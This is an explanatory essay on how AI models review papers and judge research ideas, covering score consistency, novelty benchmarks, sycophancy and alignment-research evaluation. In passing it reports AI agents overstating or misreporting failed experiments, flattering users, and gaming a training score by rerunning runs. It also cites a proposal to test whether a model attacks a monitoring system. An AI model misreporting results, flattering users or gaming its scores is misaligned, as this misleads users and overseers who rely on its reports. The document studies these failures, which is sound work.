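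Planting a flaw in a paper tests more directly whether a model understands what it has read. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) added one serious flaw in methods or statistics to each of 200 articles published in 2026 by journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws, and the best did about as well as the AAAI-26 system.

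### Scoring the same paper again

Even a model that reads a paper carefully may score it differently the next time. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes an October 2026 University of Auckland study in which Zongrui Yang's team had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave 56.5% of the papers the same score all ten times. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the figure was just over 30%.

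Voss calls this a failure of the most basic requirement for a reviewer. But ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. If every paper were equally easy to score, a model that gave its usual score 94.4% of the time would pass for only about 56% of papers, because

0.944¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

Depending on the model, 91.5% to 100% of papers had scores that stayed within one point across all ten runs. That is consistent enough to separate strong papers from weak ones, but not to decide between two similar papers.

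Other models vary more. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that repeated scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the variation follows a bell curve, two scores a model gives the same paper will differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, which is about 1.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and about 0.6 for the other two.

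AI ratings of papers vary much more between models than between repeated ratings by the same model. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers, and their average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43. The most generous reviewer rated 99% of the papers as at least a weak accept, while Anthropic's small Haiku model did so for only 7%. Repeated ratings by the same language model differed by only 0.12 to 0.81 points on average.

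A raw score therefore means little unless the reader knows what scores the model usually gives. A 5 from Haiku is above its average, while a 7 from the model with the highest average score is well below that average. Comparing each score with the model's usual scores would only partly solve this problem, because the reviewers also disagreed about which papers were better. The correlation between two reviewers' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

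Hamroun found the same disagreement about verdicts. The original articles had passed review at leading journals, but the four models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. Some published articles deserve harsh reviews, so these verdicts aren't necessarily wrong. But when a model recommends major revision or worse for every article, that recommendation doesn't help distinguish stronger articles from weaker ones.

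New model versions make this harder to manage. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) argues that anyone who uses AI scores should record which version produced them and test any cut-off before relying on it. Otherwise, an update could change the verdict on an unchanged preprint from "worth reading" to "skip it".

Averaging scores from several models helps less than averaging scores from the same number of human reviewers. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 conference submissions. Each model agreed with human reviewers about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

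The arithmetic is simple if every pair of reviewers' errors has the same correlation, ρ. The average of n reviewers is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eight reviewers are worth only 2.6. Letting the models discuss the papers didn't help, since they changed their scores together and kept their shared errors. Mueller also tried six remedies, such as choosing more varied models and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

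### Useful comments and unreliable scores

King and Worthington's results and these problems concern different outputs, so they need not conflict. A comment can be useful even if others in the review are wrong. Suppose a review makes ten criticisms, of which seven are right. The author can check each one against the relevant passage, fix seven problems and ignore the other three. Checking the mistaken criticisms takes some time, but the paper still improves.

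A score has to combine everything in the paper into one judgment. If a model finds seven small problems but misses an error that invalidates the main result, its comments may still be helpful while its score is badly wrong. The score can also be wrong if the model finds every problem but misjudges their importance. The AAAI-26 respondents saw this weakness in the reviews, which they praised for technical detail but criticised for nitpicking and for poor judgment of the paper as a whole.

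Users can't check a score the way they can check a comment. To know whether 6 out of 10 is right, they have to assess the paper themselves, which is the work they hoped to avoid. A mistake in a score therefore does more damage than one in a comment.

Expert ratings suggest that an AI reviewer's individual comments can be good even when its review is incomplete. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had scientists judge each criticism separately. On the full review, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the highest-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. King and Worthington found a higher success rate with an older model, but this result is still impressive because the comparison was with each paper's best human reviewer.

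AI reviews can make good comments and still miss many weaknesses. Mueller found that eight models together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers had raised. If each model had independently found a fifth of those weaknesses, the eight would have missed only 17% (0.8⁸), so either each model found very few or they tended to miss the same ones. However, not every weakness a human reviewer raises is real, and another human would also miss many of them. Mueller concludes that AI reviews are useful for raising concerns, but warns against using panels of models to score papers without human involvement.

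A review that finds nothing wrong is weak evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose that 30% of preprints in a field have a serious flaw, and that a model never reports a serious flaw that isn't there. A clean review then lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to 14% with the best detection rate Hamroun found, and only to 26% with the worst.

### What reviewers did when a conference allowed models

Human reviewers now use models as well, which blurs the distinction between human and AI reviews. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers. The conference had two policies. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use models to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to evaluate the paper or draft the review.

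Authors and reviewers could state which policy they preferred, and the researchers randomly assigned a policy to some of those who would accept either. The policy had almost no effect on acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) or average scores (3.31 and 3.32). Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the senior committee members who oversaw them rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

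In a survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers banned from using AI models said they had used one, and 36.5% of those under a more permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. The real figures may be higher. Detection software, which makes mistakes, classified only 52% of reviews written under the ban as human-written.

This rule-breaking makes the two groups more alike, so the experiment understates the effect of using a model, but probably not by much. About 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using one, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. If these reports are accurate, and the policy affected acceptance only by changing whether reviewers used models, the half-point difference in acceptance rates corresponds to a model-use effect of about 0.7 points (0.5/0.69).

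In the experiment, letting reviewers use models for reading and polishing had little effect on which papers were accepted. Neither policy allowed models to make the judgments, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they did. It does suggest that an author who submits to a conference hoping for a careful human reader may get a reviewer who relied on a model without saying so.

### An author with no other careful reader

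Most of these studies compare AI reviews with human ones, but an obscure preprint may have no human review. Few researchers in this position have a colleague who will spend a day on their draft or the money to pay an expert. The Unjournal offers expert evaluation outside journals, but it had published only about 55 sets of evaluations by early 2026, all in a few fields. Everyone else must choose between an AI review, which costs under a dollar, and no review.

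In that situation the AI review is usually worth having. The author's lack of reputation also matters less here than elsewhere, because a name usually changes a model's score only slightly and doesn't affect whether a criticism is valid. An author can ask for the most serious problems, with the passage behind each one, and ignore any score. Turner suggests giving a current model the manuscript and the journal's reviewer guidelines before submission, then drafting replies as if a human had raised the points. Turner also says Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, tried Claude on a paper that was already at a journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had used it sooner.

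Bloom is an experienced editor who can tell a good objection from a bad one. Rudolph, a researcher, told the medical journal publisher JMIR that AI tools could point out things he had overlooked, but sometimes proposed large experiments that would have changed the scope of the study. A newcomer might waste months on a suggestion like that, or abandon a sound paper because of a mistaken objection.

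AI review tools differ in how much they leave the author to sort good criticisms from bad. CMU tested three tools, one of them its own, on 78 papers and measured each tool's precision, the share of its criticisms that were good by CMU's benchmark. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Tool | Criticisms per paper | Precision | Good criticisms | Bad criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
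| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 | 7.9 |

CMU's tool had by far the highest precision on CMU's own benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing. But there is still a trade-off between getting more good criticisms and avoiding bad ones. An expert might prefer the longest list, which has more than twice as many good criticisms as the shortest, but someone who can't easily recognise its eight bad ones may be better off with the shortest.

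Better feedback doesn't bring a preprint any readers. King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official prompt and require authors to submit the resulting AI review and a letter about any remaining disagreements. A preprint's author could do something similar without waiting for a journal by posting an AI review and a reply to each objection. A reader who knows the field could then check the replies in a few minutes, which is less to ask of a stranger than reading the whole paper.

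Readers would have reason to be suspicious, because an author could run the review ten times and post the most favorable one. To address this, King and Worthington propose that the editor run a second review with a private prompt. A reader of a preprint can also run a new review, and should pay more attention to any serious objection the author hasn't answered than to the score.

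## Verdicts on unpublished ideas

An unpublished idea has no venue, citations or reviews, and often its author has no reputation either. An assistant asked about one has only the text and what the user says about it. Models tend to give such ideas middling scores, and they seem to judge the user's own work more leniently.

### Building a test of novelty

Asking experts to write new ideas and rate each other's is so expensive that earlier collections held only about 50 ideas. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built a much larger collection, RINoBench, from old peer reviews. They started with 6,410 submissions to the 2022 and 2023 ICLR conferences, whose reviewers had rated each paper's technical and empirical novelty. They kept the 3,535 papers whose ratings differed by no more than one point and sorted them by average rating into five grades, from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly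 innovative and novel").

A language model then condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and a proposed solution, and merged the reviewers' reasons into one justification. After quality checks, 1,381 ideas remained, each with the titles and abstracts of about 25 works its paper cited.

Seven models, including GPT-5 and o3, graded 277 of these ideas and explained their grades. They mostly gave grades of 3 or 4. Fifteen of the ideas had a human grade of 1, and no model identified any of them.

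Schopf and Färber's main measure is the F1 score. For each grade, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of that grade that were right, and recall (R) is the share of ideas with that grade that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-5 had the best score averaged over the five grades, 17.2%, but picking grades at random would give about 18.5%. Its grades differed from the human grades by 0.93 on average, while answering 3 every time would give an average error of 0.86. By these measures, the best model did no better than someone who hadn't read the ideas. The measures can't show whether models rank ideas correctly, though. A model that gave every weak idea a 3 and every strong one a 4 would score badly but still be useful for comparing them.

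The benchmark may also exaggerate models' bias against calling an idea "not novel". Schopf and Färber describe grade 1 as meaning that all aspects of the idea already exist in prior work, but they attached this description to the lowest band of reviewers' ratings after the reviewers had rated the papers. Few submissions to a leading conference contain nothing new, so a model that applied the description literally would rarely give a 1. The reviewers were also judging finished papers, including experiments that the models didn't see.

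Another limitation matters more for obscure work. Schopf and Färber took the related works only from each paper's own citations, and dropped ideas when the reviewers' reasons relied on anything else. That removed cases in which a reviewer knew of earlier work the author had missed, and such work is the main thing an author would want a novelty check to find.

### Human reasons and middling grades

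In *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa repeated the test in August 2026 with six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The best score was 17.1%, and the grades again clustered at 3 and 4. But the models' explanations covered 61% to 80% of the points in the human justifications. The researchers conclude that models often have more information about an idea's novelty than their grades reflect.

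That overlap is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the models usually gave many more reasons than people did. A model that lists every similarity to earlier work and every difference from it will include most of the reviewers' points without working out which ones matter. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in reviews of full papers. One AI reviewer's claims about novelty were about as well supported by the earlier literature as human reviewers' claims were, but only the human scores differed between accepted and rejected papers. That comparison favours people, since their scores helped decide which papers the conferences accepted.

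Schopf and colleagues also looked for the missing knowledge in the activations of nine open models. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing text. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the human grade from them. When the classifier used the activations from the end of the model's reasoning, it scored between 20.0% and 25.2%, on average 22% better than the best alternative method. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about novelty that the written grade leaves out.

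But little of that information comes from the reasoning. The classifier averaged 20.0% at the first word of the reasoning and 22.3% at the end. It had also been trained on 1,104 ideas graded by people, an advantage that a model answering a user's question doesn't have.

A middling grade is therefore very weak evidence that an idea is moderately novel. As with reviews of full papers, the written comments are more useful than the score.

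### Changing the question

Models do better when the ideas are further apart. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected two groups of abstracts from ICLR 2026. The novel ones came from highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed, and the others came from poorly rated papers with the reverse pattern. Six models judged each abstract separately as novel or not. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average F1 score of 80.5% and the weakest model had 60.7%, while guessing would give about 50%.

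But the verdicts depended heavily on the wording of the request. In another test, models saw one of the novel human ideas beside an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in a single attempt. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the human idea was always more novel, and a professor who checked 30 pairs without knowing the sources agreed on all of them. One prompt told the model that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. A second prompt left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. With the second prompt, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs.

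Some of those changes may have been moves between a choice and a tie rather than reversals, because the researchers asked about each pair six times, recorded an even split as a tie and counted ties as wrong. Mentioning reviewers also changes the task from judging novelty to predicting what reviewers thought. Since reviewers' opinions had determined which human ideas counted as novel, it makes sense that the first prompt worked better.

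Searching for earlier work helped less than expected and sometimes misled the models. In one case, a model correctly called an idea novel, then dismissed it after reading separate papers about its two components. In another, a model recognised a weak idea as a combination of known parts, but called it novel when none of the papers it received contained the whole combination. Authors should be especially wary of the second mistake, because a search can easily miss an obscure preprint containing the same idea.

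Judgments of whether a study would work are just as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 research proposals from ICLR submissions, removed the results and asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They used an ordinary prompt and a strict one, which told models to assume a proposal was weak unless it was clearly strong. The last column below assumes that half of all proposals are sound.

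| Prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Chance that an approved proposal is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 74.0% | 55% |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 65% |

Approval under the ordinary prompt is very weak evidence that a proposal is sound. Rejection is more informative, since it lowers the chance that a proposal is sound from 50% to 24%. These are averages, and the strict prompt made GPT-5.4 reject every proposal. The reviewers who labeled the proposals sound or unsound had seen the results, but the models also approved 65% of unsound proposals when the labels came from experts who had seen only the proposals.

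An author without a reputation may be tempted to make an idea sound grander. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects AI judges by having a model rewrite 600 ideas in different styles, sometimes adding or removing substance. The judges scored the more substantial version higher in only 50% of pairs. When the stronger version was written plainly and the weaker one persuasively, the stronger version scored higher 55% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so the judges weren't necessarily guessing, but they often failed to reward the better idea.

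### Waiting to see what the field does

Another way to test a verdict is to compare it with what happened later. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) had Llama 3.3 propose 200 research ideas on ten AI topics. For half of the ideas, the model could consult papers published before June 2023, and for the other half it had only the topic's name. Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025.

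A later paper counts as a match if its title and abstract are similar enough in meaning to the idea. Each paper p has an impact score

h(p) = 0.6 × c(p) + 0.4 × v(p)

where c(p) is the paper's citation count on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most cited paper in the collection, and v(p) is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea's score is the highest h(p) among its matches, or zero if it has none.

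This formula weights the venue heavily. If the most cited paper has 20,000 citations and the least cited has none, a conference paper with 100 citations scores 0.403, while a preprint with 2,000 citations scores only 0.06. The median score of the ideas that drew on earlier papers was also 0.403, so nearly all of a typical idea's score probably came from matching a paper at a leading conference.

Ideas that drew on earlier papers had an average score of 0.297 for later impact, compared with 0.119 for the rest. An AI judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same rating for overall quality (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10) and rated the second group as more novel. The judge's novelty ratings correlated negatively with later impact in the first group (−0.29) and less strongly in the second (−0.14), where the correlation could be chance. One vague proposal for a game-theoretic framework got 8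 out of 10 but matched nothing. Jiang concludes that models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

The negative correlation has other possible explanations. Jiang acknowledges that the measure has a conformity bias. It gives higher scores to ideas that the field went on to pursue and zero to a brilliant one that nobody took up. An idea on a busy topic also has more papers to match. If it resembles many later papers, it probably resembles many earlier ones too, so a low novelty rating may be correct. Comparing each idea with papers from before June 2023 as well would help test this.

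Timing is also a problem because the judge, a 2025 model, had probably learned about many of the later papers and could recognize ideas that had since appeared in print. The model that proposed the ideas had training data up to December 2023, six months past the cut-off. This gap allowed the training data to include some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate, although Jiang calls it a safety margin. One of the successes matched IP-Adapter, a method for guiding image generators, which came out in August 2023.

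The study also used only one judge, so it can't show that models in general misjudge novelty. But it does give authors a reason not to treat a novelty rating as a forecast of impact.

### Praise for the user's own theory

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. It is a particular risk for someone with an unpublished theory, who may have no referee or colleague to contradict the assistant.

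*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) was posted in September 2025 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. It warns people who have developed a theory in long conversations with an assistant. The warning signs it lists include no previous publications in the field, newly invented terms, and an assistant that praises the person as well as the idea. According to the post, far more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs, but it gives no count. Models have also improved a great deal since it was published.

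The post advises users to give a written summary to a different model, with memory turned off, without revealing that the idea is their own. It also advises them to decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and not to take a critical answer back to the first assistant, which may explain the criticism away.

But the recommended prompt isn't neutral. It mentions people who "have been fooled" into thinking that their research is new, and the results from Ho and colleagues suggest that a sceptical prompt can make a model reject good ideas along with bad ones. A user could test for this by running the same prompt on a sound but little-known paper from the same field. If the model dismisses that paper too, its verdict on the user's idea is weak evidence.

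One reader of *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* suggested asking a model whether an idea has prior art instead of whether it is novel, because models too readily answer yes to the second question. Another reader recognised their own project in the list of warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". This reader had written to experts and received no reply, so they decided to prepare the work for peer review, where someone would have to read it. They warned that people with sensible ideas could be discouraged too.

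The post offers no experiment to support its advice about hiding ownership. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, using 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first evaluated each post as the account of an unnamed narrator, then replied to the same text as a message from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had judged some narrators to be in the wrong, and it withheld that judgment from the user in 28% of those cases. Llama 3.3 did so in 46% of its cases. Changes in the other direction were rare. Most models withheld these judgments more often when told that the user had been feeling sad, lonely or distressed.

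These figures probably overstate the effect of ownership alone. The first request was for an evaluation, while the second contained only the post, so a model might have offered sympathy because nobody had asked for a verdict. An author who asks for criticism may get more of it. The posts were also about personal conflicts, and a model may mention a flaw in an experiment more readily than a flaw in someone's behaviour.

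Models favour the user's existing views in other settings too. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined a chatbot's first replies to people facing 30 decisions. The chatbot gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it in 24 cases, and more against it in two. It flattered the user in 29 cases and criticised the user in none.

Someone who has worked on a theory with an assistant may call it "our theory", which could make the assistant's verdict less reliable. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open models factual questions along with a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points when the wrong answer was attributed to an unnamed expert, and by 29 when it was presented as something "we think". But the "we think" prompts also included the question "What do we think the answer is?", to which repeating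 the wrong answer is arguably the correct reply. Whether users called themselves experts made almost no difference.

Hiding who owns an idea won't remove every source of undeserved praise. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes AI agents that reported success after their experiments had clearly failed. One of them, Claude Code, claimed "seminal contributions" for its own work whatever the results were. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 behaved sycophantically on 36% of a set of deliberately contradictory maths problems. If a user's equations are inconsistent, an assistant may work through them without objecting.

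### One idea under three labels

Suppose a user has a two-page idea for finding mislabelled medical images by looking for cases where several small models disagree. The user submits it in three separate conversations, with memory turned off, and each time asks for a score from 1 to 10 and a list of the most serious problems. Only the way the user introduces it changes, from "my idea" to "a colleague's idea" to "a paper from a leading laboratory".

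| Comparison | What the evidence predicts | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| All three labels | Middling novelty scores, with reasons that an expert might also give | Whether any label makes "not novel" a more likely verdict |
| "My idea" and "a colleague's idea" | Milder criticism of "my idea" | How much the score changes when the request is otherwise identical |
| "A leading laboratory" and "a colleague's idea" | A slightly higher score for the laboratory | Whether prestige matters more for two pages than for a full manuscript |
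| "My idea" and "a leading laboratory" | No clear winner, since both labels may raise the score | Which effect is stronger |

The prediction about the laboratory is based on the manuscript audits, including Alharbi's. In those audits, an institution's name usually changed the score only slightly, though a famous economist's name could matter more. The effect could be larger here because two pages give a reader less to judge, so reputation is more useful. The word "paper" also suggests that the experiments are finished. To separate these influences, an experimenter would need two more labels, "an idea from a leading laboratory" and "a paper by unknown authors".

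The effect of writing "a colleague's idea" instead of "my idea" is harder to predict. A model might be polite about a colleague's idea too, or treat the question as a request for help finding faults. *Syco-bench*, a public benchmark, measures how much more models favour an idea when it belongs to the user than when it belongs to someone else. Results differ substantially between models, and a model's result on this test is a poor predictor of its results on the benchmark's other tests of sycophancy.

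The Unjournal's funding proposal, *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation*, includes a similar comparison for research. It would compare ratings of "my paper" with ratings from a model told to imitate a human peer reviewer. The two conditions would differ in the model's task as well as in whose paper it is, and the experiment by Sternlicht and colleagues shows how much mentioning reviewers can matter on its own.

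A user who tries each label once, such as "my idea" and "a colleague's idea", won't learn much, because scores also vary from run to run. Researchers would need to test many ideas repeatedly, including a version of each with a serious flaw, since a higher score does more harm when it hides a problem. Suppose a model gives the sound version 7 and the flawed version 4 when they are labeled as a colleague's. If "my idea" raises both scores by one point, the author can still tell them apart. But if it raises only the flawed version's score, to 6, the author loses most of the warning.

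## Judging alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Much of it appears as forum posts and preprints. The organisers of the Alignment journal, a planned publication for the field, say that such work often gets no deep expert review unless it is among the most popular.

Many questions in alignment research also have no quick test. They may concern AI systems that don't exist yet, or require someone to establish what a model believes or intends, so it is tempting to judge the work by who wrote it. Assistants respond to reputation in this field too. In the experiment by Jinadu and colleagues, new reputation cues changed 27.3% of recommendations on alignment, though some of those changes were probably random.

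An assistant that could judge the content would have less need of reputation. One benchmark tests this with proposals that have no named author.

### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Anthropic published the benchmark in August 2026.

The team started with 93 real proposals from Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted them. The team added some questions of its own, and Claude then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test hadn't thought of. One of the resulting proposals was to measure whether a model attacks a monitoring system more successfully after seeing records of its own earlier runs inside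 that system.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also said how confident they were.

Researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time before the discussions, about what chance would produce, and 49% of the time afterward, so discussion didn't increase agreement overall. Among preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues attribute the 68% to the combination of discussion and confidence, but with 70 comparisons before and 58 after, chance could explain the rise.

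Some disagreements had mundane causes. A model classified 129 disagreements and attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal. It attributed 23% to the two researchers expecting different experimental results, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations.

To get clearer answers, the team kept only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and used no proposal more than ten times. This left 92 pairs. In the 85 pairs where a comparison was possible, other researchers' scores supported the same choice an estimated 77% of the time.

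The table shows how often some of the 19 models chose the preferred proposal. Guessing would score 50%. The first column averages results with and without the original question in the prompt.

| Judge | All 92 pairs | 74 pairs from different questions, questions shown | 18 pairs from the same question, question shown | The same 18 pairs, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (estimate) | 77% | 76% | 82% | – |
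| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |

Each model's overall score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. It was also the best of 19 results, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would typically score about 60% too. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as its reasoning effort increased, which is some further evidence that it wasn't guessing.

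Its 69% on pairs from different questions is stronger evidence, with a margin of about 11 points, but it scored only 31% on pairs from the same question. The instructions told people and models to judge the ideas themselves, not how well they answered the question. Yet the models' explanations relied mainly on fit with the question in 42% of same-question pairs, compared with 5% of different-question pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by 17 points on average. Someone who describes a problem and asks an assistant to choose between two proposals may therefore get the one that better matches the description, even if the other is better research.

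The gap between models and people is also less certain than it looks. Four proposals appeared in ten pairs each. When the pairs containing those proposals are excluded, 52 remain. Fable 5 scored 62% on these and the researchers about 70%, a difference that chance could explain.

The ranking of models also depends on what they are asked. In the main test, each model predicted a particular researcher's preference, and Fable 5 scored 60% to Opus 5's 51%. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgment, which is closer to what a user would want, Opus 5 rose to 62% and Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

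Five models also rated which proposal in each pair was more novel. These ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), but for most models they were nearly unrelated to the model's own preferences. As in the general novelty benchmarks, the models seemed to have useful information that they didn't use in their verdicts.

### Whose preferences count as correct

Since the proposals had no authors, reputation can't explain any of these results. But the answers counted as correct are researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. One researcher supplied about 40% of the answers. The people who checked them came from the same two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre, so their agreement may partly reflect shared training and interests.

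The scoring guide also defined quality by one institution's standards. A proposal earned a 5 if it was as good as one from a mentor in Anthropic's programme, the sort that would make a good post on the company's alignment blog. Claude had already selected proposals partly for their similarity to the programme's own. Selecting them this way was sensible for getting realistic proposals, but would tend to exclude ideas from outside the field's usual approaches.

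Keeping only confident preferences has a similar drawback, because it excludes any proposal that leaves every expert unsure, as some unfamiliar ideas probably do. A model could match the researchers on every pair and still dismiss a good idea that they would also dismiss.

### Research with a measurable result

Some alignment research can be tested quickly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a 2026 Anthropic project in which AI agents looked for ways to train ten faults out of small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

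Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score from a separate program and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

Share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

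A method that takes a model from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 64% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 43%, but its geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on just one benchmark.

The agents produced 1,601 methods. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the method chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas on seven of the faults from 28 experienced researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

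This doesn't show that the agents started with better ideas. Each researcher's idea got one try with no chance to revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck helped them too. It does show how little reputation matters once a good test exists, because the scoring program would give a method the same score whether it came from a student or a famous laboratory.

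Fame may still have affected which methods were tested. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one approach from a 2023 paper, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique. In separate runs on these two faults, the researchers accepted only methods that a model judged sufficiently novel. These methods scored at least as well as the usual approaches on the benchmarks, but in open-ended tests one did much better and the other did worse.

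Measured results can also miss damage to a model's other abilities. The trained models had to pass a check on general abilities, and all the reported methods passed because the check was too imprecise to reject drops of 10 to 12 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about that much in five of them. The team also found agents cheating in 39 attempts (2.4%), mostly by rerunning the same training in the hope of a luckier score, but none of these attempts became a reported method.

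The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that difficulty evaluating alignment research could limit how much of it AI can safely take over. Developers who can tell good research from bad can train a model to produce more of the good kind and check whether each change helps. Without that ability, the model may learn to produce work that only looks good, or people may not know how to judge its output.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science, than about conceptual research, where people check an argument mainly by thinking about it. Chen and colleagues had benchmarks for all ten faults, but there is no comparable score for an argument about how a future AI system might deceive its developers, or for a new definition of honesty in a model.

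He also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Reputation is evidence about the process, which puts unknown researchers at a particular disadvantage when their work is conceptual. People often have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the answer right, but they have less evidence that a stranger or an AI system is.

Direct human evaluation may not be enough because, as Carlsmith notes, people disagree about which existing alignment research is good. *TASTE* found 53% agreement on proposals for empirical projects, which gives some idea of how much they disagree. Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using it to test and improve ways of evaluating other alignment research.

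### How forums screen posts

Moderators at LessWrong, where many alignment researchers post, don't let first-time writers include any AI-written text. Under the site's original policy, established users could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the post. The guideline was to spend at least a minute on every 50 words.

LessWrong later began requiring authors to put AI-written text in labelled blocks. It also extended its automatic screening from new users to approved ones, so it rejects posts if the text outside those blocks looks too much like AI writing.

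In July, the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, began automatically labelling AI-written posts. A detector called Pangram scores each new post, and the site labels it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unlabelled. Authors used to disclose their AI use themselves, but some disclosed trivial uses while others claimed to have edited a post far more than they had. The moderators say that the detector has been "remarkably accurate", but they give no figures. They set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label, and authors can dispute a label.

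The moderators' argument is about readers' time. LessWrong adopted its policy because more and more submissions seemed to be AI-written. The EA Forum's moderators describe posts that look worth reading but contain only a few bullet points' worth of ideas, or none. A reader may have to finish such a post to find this out, even though its author may have spent only a minute on it.

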